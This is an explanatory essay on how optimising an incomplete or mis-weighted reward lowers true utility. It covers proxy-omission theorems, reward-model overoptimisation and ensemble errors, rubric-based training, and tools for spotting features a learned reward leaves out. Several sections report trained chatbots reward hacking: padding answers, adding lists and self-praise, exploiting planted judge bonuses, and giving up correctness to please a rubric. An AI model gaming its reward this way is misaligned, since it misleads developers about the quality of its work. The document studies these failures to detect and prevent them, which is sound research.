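Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The paper gives no starting values, so the figures below assume that the features start at (1, 1, 7, 7), that none can fall below 0, and that the system treats revenue and engagement alike, and diversity and well-being alike.

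| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back to its starting level | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete proxy works very well at first, and a designer who stopped the system halfway would get the best possible outcome. But the last 1% of the proxy's rise, from 14 to 14.14, lowers utility by 1.86 points, because the system gives up the remaining diversity and well-being to free hardly any resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features they put in the proxy.

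### How large a weight is enough?

A learned reward seldom gives a feature a weight of exactly zero. The calculation can cover this case by letting revenue and engagement have a weight of 1 in the proxy, while diversity and well-being have a weight of w. The system then ends with features in proportion to their weights, and the final utility is

10√2 · (1 + w) / √(1 + w²)

This extension is an illustrative calculation and does not come from the paper.

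| Weight w | Final diversity and well-being (each) | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 14.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0.14 (one seventh) | 1 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 20.0 |

Optimisation leaves people worse off than doing nothing if the feature gets less than one seventh of its proper weight. The reward model in the imagined test of care-home plans represented the father's consent, and its score moved in the right direction, but it gave consent only about a twentieth of its proper weight, which would not be enough here.

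The table also supports the optimists, because a weight that is wrong by a factor of two still achieves three of the four points that a perfect reward would gain. This result depends on the trade-off between diversity and revenue, though. If each unit of diversity always reduced revenue by exactly one unit, the system would give up all the diversity for any weight below 1, even 0.99.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study rewards that rise with every feature people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Their result uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise without another falling. They prove that some reward of this kind will, in the limit of optimisation, bring people's utility down to η or less if and only if some state on the frontier has a utility of η or less.

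In the recommendation example, the frontier includes (10, 0, 0, 0), where utility is only 10. A reward that counts all four features can therefore lead to lower utility than one that omits two of them. For instance, weights of 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 lead to a utility of 10.3. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but which could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

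They stress that they show only that such rewards exist, not how likely training is to produce one. The same caution applies to their finding that a reward can match people's values closely almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Their proof adds a thin spike of high reward at the worst state, which they agree is not natural for a learner to acquire.

Giving a feature too much weight can also do harm. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward to an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards what people want. The policy that earns the most proxy reward stays at that step forever.

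### How bad can it get?

Utility in the recommendation example cannot fall below 0, because no feature can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers worlds in which features can fall much further. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states (C(s) ≤ 0) with utility of at least u is compact. Then for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every feature k that the proxy omits, there is a threshold B such that optimising the proxy drives utility to u or below whenever bₖ, the lowest value feature k can take, is less than B. The converse also holds.

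Compactness here means, loosely, that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Under that condition, the robot will reduce utility to any given level, however low, if a left-out feature can fall far enough.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming paper by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example with two features. Utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and a robot optimises a proxy that counts only happiness. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6. If beauty cannot go below 0, the robot ends with a utility of about 4.25. If the floor is −10, the final utility is about −5.7, and if it is −100, about −95.7. Compared with a floor of 0, either lower floor adds less than 0.1 to happiness.

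Neth has two objections to Theorem 2 as an account of when proxies fail. One is that the theorem is too weak, because it doesn't establish that a proxy will do harm in the world as it is. If the same robot starts at (2, 2) with a floor of 0, utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds, but the floor prevents any loss.

The compactness assumption is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. For example, applying the sigmoid function σ to x + y keeps utility between 0 and 1. The ranking of all outcomes is unchanged and the robot behaves exactly as before, but the theorem no longer applies.

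Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some feature outside the proxy is currently above its floor and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the robot makes things worse. The condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), as it should. Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommendation example doesn't meet it, because the system could give up diversity alone and reach a utility of 17.3, above the initial 16. Utility still falls to 14.1, because the system gives up well-being too.

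On this account, a left-out feature is most at risk when the world has plenty of it, since there is more to trade away. Neth also points out that these results are about the long run and don't show how soon the decline begins.

### Holding still, or changing the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to let the objective refer to the full state, so that the robot can hold every omitted feature at its present value while it improves the others. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain. But in the recommendation example, a system under this rule could not change anything, because every increase in revenue or engagement needs resources from somewhere else. They also concede that it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of features unchanged.

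The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. The designers work out each feature's sensitivity, which is the utility a small increase adds divided by the cost it adds. In the recommendation example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so it starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The designers put the most sensitive features in the proxy and watch how the sensitivities change. When all four features equal 5, their sensitivities all equal 0.1, so the designers switch the system off and keep a utility of 20. This works only if the designers react faster than the system changes the world and the system doesn't waste resources.

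Neth replies that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters, yet this remedy requires them to measure every feature and its effect on utility. A less demanding rule is to stop when things start getting worse, but the harm may appear late, have some other cause, or go unnoticed. For reward models, the nearest equivalent to updating is to collect new comparisons between the trained chatbot's answers. These can restore a lost feature only if labellers notice that it is missing.

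### Reward models that agree until training starts

Real training eventually stops, so whether the decline arrives early enough to matter is an empirical question. The classic evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and then optimised against the proxies. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first rose with the square root of the divergence from the original model, then stalled or fell. This divergence, K, measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved.

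Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that ordinary testing reveals little about this. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same data, which gave 25 per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models in each group had almost the same accuracy. At the largest size, they predicted people's choices between summaries with 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

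The agreement did not hold when the researchers used the reward models to choose answers. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time, and each gave the other's picks significantly lower scores. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave each other's picks much higher scores, so they were a poor check on each other. The disagreements grew during reinforcement learning.

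In the Oxford experiments on love and freedom, the base models came from different companies, but here changing the random seed was enough to make the reward models differ. The training comparisons evidently left much of the reward undetermined, and ordinary test pairs rarely revealed this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation that strong optimisation moves a chatbot towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

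More data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much true reward any method can gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The theory unrealistically assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, but a law of this form closely fitted the experimental results. In those experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

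Even this slow improvement assumes that the labels reflect everything that matters. The gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the labels could not have left out a feature that the final score counted.

### Ensembles and shared mistakes

If reward models disagree under optimisation, averaging several of them should help, since a bad answer would need overly high scores from most of them at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), who used labels generated by a model, concluded that such ensembles were effective. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels, were more cautious.

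In one test, ensembles of five reward models picked better summaries than single reward models did. The summaries were picked by best-of-n selection, and a larger reward model judged whether each one beat an ordinary summary. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from separate pretraining runs. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the score being optimised kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from separate pretraining runs.

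Some failures survived even in the best ensembles:

- About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in the form of a list. After training, the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- When the reward measured only whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The last of these closely resembles Theorem 1. The reward included accuracy but not informativeness, and the model gave up informativeness for accuracy. All five reward models in the ensemble gave the outputs high scores, so averaging them didn't prevent this. The reward models are now old and had at most 3 billion parameters, but the argument about shared errors doesn't depend on their size.

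Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put that argument into a formula. If each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the errors of five judges have a correlation of 0.6, their average is only as reliable as that of 1.5 independent judges. The average of a hundred such judges would be as reliable as that of 1.7. Averaging does not remove the error the judges share, and a search over more candidate answers finds more extreme cases of it.

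Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the judges' scores alone. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so finding the shared error requires an outside measure of quality.

### Training against a rubric

A written rubric makes it clearer what the reward contains, but chatbots can overoptimise it too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. During training, a language-model judge checked the model's answers against a rubric for each question, and during evaluation, three stronger models applied the same rubrics.

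With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training score climbed while the stronger judges' score levelled off. The researchers measured how often all three stronger judges rejected criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge it stayed between 15% and 21%, so a good judge prevents much of the problem.

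The better judge did not fully prevent the problem. After medical training with it, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

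The weighting of the rubrics is a likely reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. The reward therefore largely left out correctness and brevity, much as it left out diversity and well-being in the recommendation example. The evidence for this is correlational, and the judges without rubrics were language models with their own biases. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the better judge kept improving until the end of training.

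Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how long a chatbot takes to find a flaw planted in its reward. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each combination of two tasks and four such features, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight.

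| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

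An odds ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than other answers during the first 60 steps. Within each task, the model found a bonus sooner when the feature was more closely associated with good answers, probably because ordinary training was already reinforcing the feature along with good answers. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible.

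After finding a bonus, the model exploited it faster when the feature was easier for it to produce. The set format spread slowly, and the model produced it only 66% of the time when directly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A developer who ended a trial run after 400 steps would have missed the problem. For the same reason, the two combinations without exploitation offer limited reassurance. Wang and colleagues suspect that longer training would have exposed those flaws too.

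*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that, without planted flaws, an independent measure of quality rose, peaked and then declined while the training score kept improving. On one set of research questions, it fell 22 points from its peak. The proposed remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the chatbot never trains against the same rubric for long. This makes the existing criteria harder to exploit, but it cannot add a missing criterion about the father's consent. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in the rubric before training begins, when a missing criterion is still easy to add.

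## Can anyone detect what a learned reward leaves out?

Developers can add a missing criterion before training only if somebody notices that it is missing. With a short list of features, a program can sometimes detect that something is missing before anyone has identified it, because a list that omits what people care about doesn't explain their behaviour well.

### An alarm for short lists

Bobu and colleagues built this alarm for the robot arm in their 2020 study. Their model of a noisily rational person includes a number, β, for how closely the person's choices follow the reward. Written with a cost C to minimise, the probability of a path τ is

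p(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C_θ(τ))

If β is 0, the person chooses paths at random. The larger β is, the more reliably the person picks the path with the lowest cost. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimated it along with the weights θ. Doubling all the weights and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged, so the researchers kept θ at a fixed length to make values of β comparable.

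The robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights it can consider. The person's behaviour then looks close to random under any assumption about which listed features they care about. The robot can stop and ask for clarification, or disregard the input.

A single push calls for a quicker estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. For an arm with seven joints, k is 7. If λ = 1, the push has a squared size of 10, and the gentlest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, then little of the effort was wasted and β̂ is 3.5. If the gentlest equivalent push instead has a squared size of 1, most of the push probably served some other purpose, and β̂ is 0.39.

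In a test with 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when their pushes concerned a feature on the robot's list than when they concerned one that was missing from it (p = 0.0017). Demonstrations gave similar results. When 12 people demonstrated keeping the cup away from a laptop, a listed feature, ten of the demonstrations made the robot highly confident of the right weights.

β can also be low when no feature is missing. The robot's list included closeness to the table, and the best path under its formula lowered the cup to table height immediately and kept it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β may mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people act, rather than that its list lacks a feature.

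### How a flexible network could silence the alarm

Suppose the laptop's owner demonstrates four trips, always detouring around the laptop, twice with the cup high and twice with it low. Each trip has four possible paths: direct or detour, with the cup high or low. If height is the robot's only feature, no preference about height predicts these choices better than chance. The best-fitting β is therefore 0, the four demonstrations have a combined probability of (1/4)⁴, or about 0.004, and the robot flags a problem.

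A network that reads the whole scene could instead learn that the owner likes curved paths, which is one of the explanations Hwang and colleagues listed for such a detour. With β = 3 and a gap of one unit between curved and straight paths, each demonstration has a probability of 0.48, and all four together have a probability of about 0.05, 13 times as high as before. β is now high and there is no flag, but the reward still doesn't respond to the laptop. If somebody moves the laptop to one side, the robot's curved path may pass over it.

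Extending this from short lists to networks is an inference. Bobu and colleagues warned of this problem in expressive models but did not test it, because their robot reasoned about only a few features. They expect the alarm to need much more input, varied enough that no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it.

Other experiments in this field are consistent with the inference. In two of them, a good fit to the data hid errors in the learned reward. Deep IRL closely reproduced its demonstrations but got the reward wrong elsewhere, and the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained agreed with each other on ordinary test data but not under optimisation.

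However, real reward models do not fit all their training data, so there may still be some warning that they leave something out. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model (435 million parameters) trained partly on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. After training, the model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs.

A poor fit can have several causes. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answers were helpful and harmless. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people's choices in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on the collection, but in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. The researchers attribute part of the misfit to noisy labels. People may also have been responding to something that neither model took into account, and we can't tell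 from these percentages which explanation is right. A missing feature that decided one pair in 1,000 would be too small to notice, since it would account for at most 0.1 of the 26 percentage points.

### Questions about features already on the list

Robots have a better chance of finding a feature when they can name it but the demonstrations don't settle its weight. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* starts with how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup tilts by 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 degrees, and passes the laptop at 10, 45, 20, 60 and 15 centimetres. The owner evidently controlled the tilt. The distance may not have mattered, or the owner may have neglected it, but ordinary IRL would treat the variation as evidence of a low weight.

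Variances in degrees and centimetres aren't comparable, so the researchers simulate demonstrations that optimise each feature and demonstrations that ignore it. The robot compares the variance it observes with the variance in both simulated sets, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible set of neglected features. It tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. When it refits the weights, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for those features and on the old ones for the rest.

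In simulation, ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of four relevant features, and up to five more demonstrations followed. Choosing the features this way generally recovered the true reward faster than choosing them at random. It also worked after GPT-5.2 had screened out four irrelevant objects in the scene, such as an apple and a fork.

The researchers then tested the explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. The learned reward improved slightly when the robot named the neglected feature (by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1) and got slightly worse when it didn't. Most of this advantage came from knowing which demonstrations to rely on for each feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting of demonstrations in every condition, the differences were no longer significant.

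In another condition, participants watched the robot act on its flawed reward before they corrected it. They had heard all four objectives, yet in 9 of 24 tasks they reported emphasising only features other than the neglected one. When the robot named the neglected feature, this happened in 1 of 24 tasks. Evidently, people can't reliably work out which consideration is missing by watching a failure, even when they have heard the full list.

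*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons, which take less physical effort. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features people attended to, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then shows people the pairs of paths that should reduce its uncertainty most, and the two paths in a pair tend to differ in the neglected features.

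In simulation, choosing questions this way made the learned reward score 13.0% higher than standard questions did after five comparisons, and 11.3% higher after ten. In a study with 12 people, this method and telling people which feature to look at each improved the reward (p < 0.001 for both). But the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis in every condition, so the study didn't test whether the robot could make that diagnosis itself.

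Naming a feature also doesn't determine how much weight it should get. In simulations with one neglected feature, directing attention to it alone improved the learned reward at first but later made it worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant in the study was also unsure how much priority to give the feature.

Like the variance test, this method can only check features on a list supplied in advance. The variance test could also miss a listed feature if the room keeps it nearly constant. If the person always stands in the far corner, the cup's distance from the person will hardly vary, which may look like careful control.

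### Tools that read a trained reward

For reward models that score text, researchers have looked for features in the network, in its scores and in its training data. One tool for searching the network is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret each direction by reading the texts that activate it. The 2024 blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a dictionary of about 32,000 directions for each of six layers in a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers used an approximate calculation to pick the 300 directions likely to affect the reward most, then removed these from the hidden state one at a time and rescored the answers.

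They found some silly preferences. Web addresses and the phrase "I don't know" lowered the reward. Adding an exchange of thanks to a correct answer about the capital of France raised it, and so did telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong." A commenter traced the penalty for web addresses to the training data, where they appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199.

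The directions usually explained only part of a difference in reward. For web addresses, removing the five most important directions still left a gap. The base model, GPT-J, was already weak when the post appeared, so these quirks are poor evidence about current reward models. The unexplained part of the difference is more relevant here, because nobody can say which features it contains.

Revel and colleagues worked from the scores instead. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in the HH-RLHF collection for 19 features chosen in advance, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added:

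r(t) = a + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + b₁₉t₁₉ + error

Each *t* is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and *a* accounts for differences between prompts. Before the reward model was trained on this collection, it scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than comparable harmful ones. Afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher, and its bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

These estimates depend on the list of 19 features, which can itself leave out something the reward responds to. If a missing feature usually accompanies eloquence, the regression may attribute that feature's effect to eloquence.

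*UNMASK* describes a search that doesn't require users to list patterns in advance. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The search keeps the patterns that predict the label in two separate samples of the data. For text classifiers, a further step edits the pattern out of the text to test whether the trained model relied on it. This step is necessary because a model may not use a pattern that predicts the label in its data. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either of the two models tested.

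The researchers also ran the search on RewardBench 2 comparisons, without any reward model. In the safety subset, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. In the Precise_IF subset, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. They write that they can't tell whether this subset has no surface signal or has one that their programs can't express. The same ambiguity would arise with the father's consent, because it would be very hard to write a one-line program that checks whether a care-home plan respects his wishes.

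*RewardExplainer* starts with two answers that a reward model has scored differently. A language model, the explainer, proposes behaviours that might explain the difference, such as answering the question before giving context. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers train the explainer on both the explanations that passed and those that failed.

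For one reward model built on Llama 3, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. The researchers used 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based model to identify six dubious preferences, including those for padding, polished vocabulary and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. Retraining that model on examples where worse answers had these qualities raised its score on a test of reward hacking from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining it on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so most of the gain may have come from more training.

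### Why absence is harder to find than presence

An unwanted feature changes the scores. If adding a web address lowers the reward, the drop can lead a researcher to the cause. But if the reward gives no weight to the father's consent, the score is the same whether or not he consents, so the researcher has no change to investigate.

A sparse autoencoder might well contain a direction for consent, and researchers could confirm that removing it leaves the reward unchanged. But removing most of the other directions also leaves the reward unchanged, as it should in most cases, because a good reward depends on very little of what is in a text. Researchers can't tell from the network alone which of these directions should affect the reward.

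*RewardExplainer* may even make this kind of omission harder to see. If the explainer proposes that a plan scored higher because it checks for consent, and the reward model doesn't respond to consent, the proposal should fail the editing test and can then become a training example of what not to propose. This suits a tool meant to describe what the reward model does, but someone looking for missing values should start with the discarded proposals. Many will have been discarded because the explanation was wrong or the edit was clumsy, so a person would still have to sort through them.

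The regression in *SEAL* revealed that the earlier reward model failed to reward harmlessness, because the researchers had put harmlessness on their list. *UNMASK* offers a rough measure of what an open search misses. In a collection of online comments, the patterns it found covered six of the eight identity groups that people had annotated, but not "male" or "female". The researchers could identify these two gaps only by comparing the results with the annotated groups.

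Other methods also need a standard from outside the reward being inspected to detect a missing value. Exhaustive token search can show that a word ranks low, but only a comparison with people's rankings suggests that it ranks too low. Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal an omission that all its members share. The food-ordering agent's judge flagged problems outside its rubric because the language model had already learned what a good order looks like.

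### Changing one feature and nothing else

Once someone has a candidate, a counterfactual test like the one with the two care-home plans can measure its weight. If a share p of people choose the version with the feature, the proportion of its proper weight that the reward gives it is

(r(with) − r(without)) / log(p / (1 − p))

The numbers below are invented. Each row compares a care-home plan containing the sentence with the same plan containing a neutral sentence of equal length.

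| Sentence in the plan | People choosing it | Score difference their choices imply | Score difference in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the father agrees | 88% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Corrects the care home's monthly fee | 82% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Confirms the parking permit | 52% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fee row shows that the reward model can respond to one sentence in a long plan by roughly the right amount. The permit row shows how little an unimportant sentence moves the score. Without these comparisons, the 0.1 for consent might only mean that the model barely reacts to single sentences.

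The test must be repeated, but sometimes 25 pairs are enough. If swapping one harmless sentence for another typically shifts the score by 0.5 in either direction, the average over 25 pairs is uncertain by about 0.1, which is precise enough to distinguish an average difference of 0.1 from one of 2.0. Distinguishing 0.1 from zero would take several hundred pairs, but a developer would have reason to worry about either result.

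The hardest part is changing only one thing in an answer. In one published example from *RewardExplainer*, a muddled answer about waves ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The edit was meant to add a request for the user to say which type of wave they meant, but it replaced the odd question with that request. The score rose from −4.16 to −1.69, and some of the rise may have come from deleting the question.

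Careful editing reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Two language-model judges gave the *RewardExplainer* edits average scores above 9 out of 10 for making the intended change and preserving the rest. In an audit of 100 *UNMASK* edits, 94 left the correct label unchanged. But *UNMASK* notes that no edit can hold every other property of a text fixed.

The pairs also have to cover different situations, because a sentence about consent might not affect a reward model's score for an ordinary plan but might change it a lot when the father in the prompt has refused to move.

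### Reading a list or probing a model

A hand-written list is much easier to inspect than a neural network, but in both cases somebody has to think of consent before checking for it.

A learned reward makes it easier to test for a missing feature that someone has already thought of. Because it can score any text, the tester can measure the weight it gives to consent, or to the interests of a neighbour or a farmed fish, without building a sensor or defining the feature in code. The tester can also see whether the weight is zero, slightly low or far too high, and how it changes between situations.

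Language models make this possible on a large scale. A developer could have one propose 1,000 considerations and write 25 pairs of answers for each. Scoring the resulting 50,000 answers would be easy. Most of the work would be having people judge the 25,000 pairs, which is necessary because their choices determine which considerations ought to move the score. If those people overlook the same things as the original labellers, a reward that leaves those things out will pass the test.

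With the short list, a low β can signal a problem that nobody has put into words, which probing can't do. A developer could try to recover some of this advantage by fitting a simple reward with a few readable features to the same comparisons as the large model, then reading the pairs that the simple reward explains worst. Many would be labelling mistakes. In the others, people might have been responding to something the developer had not thought to list, and the developer could then test the large model for it with counterfactuals.
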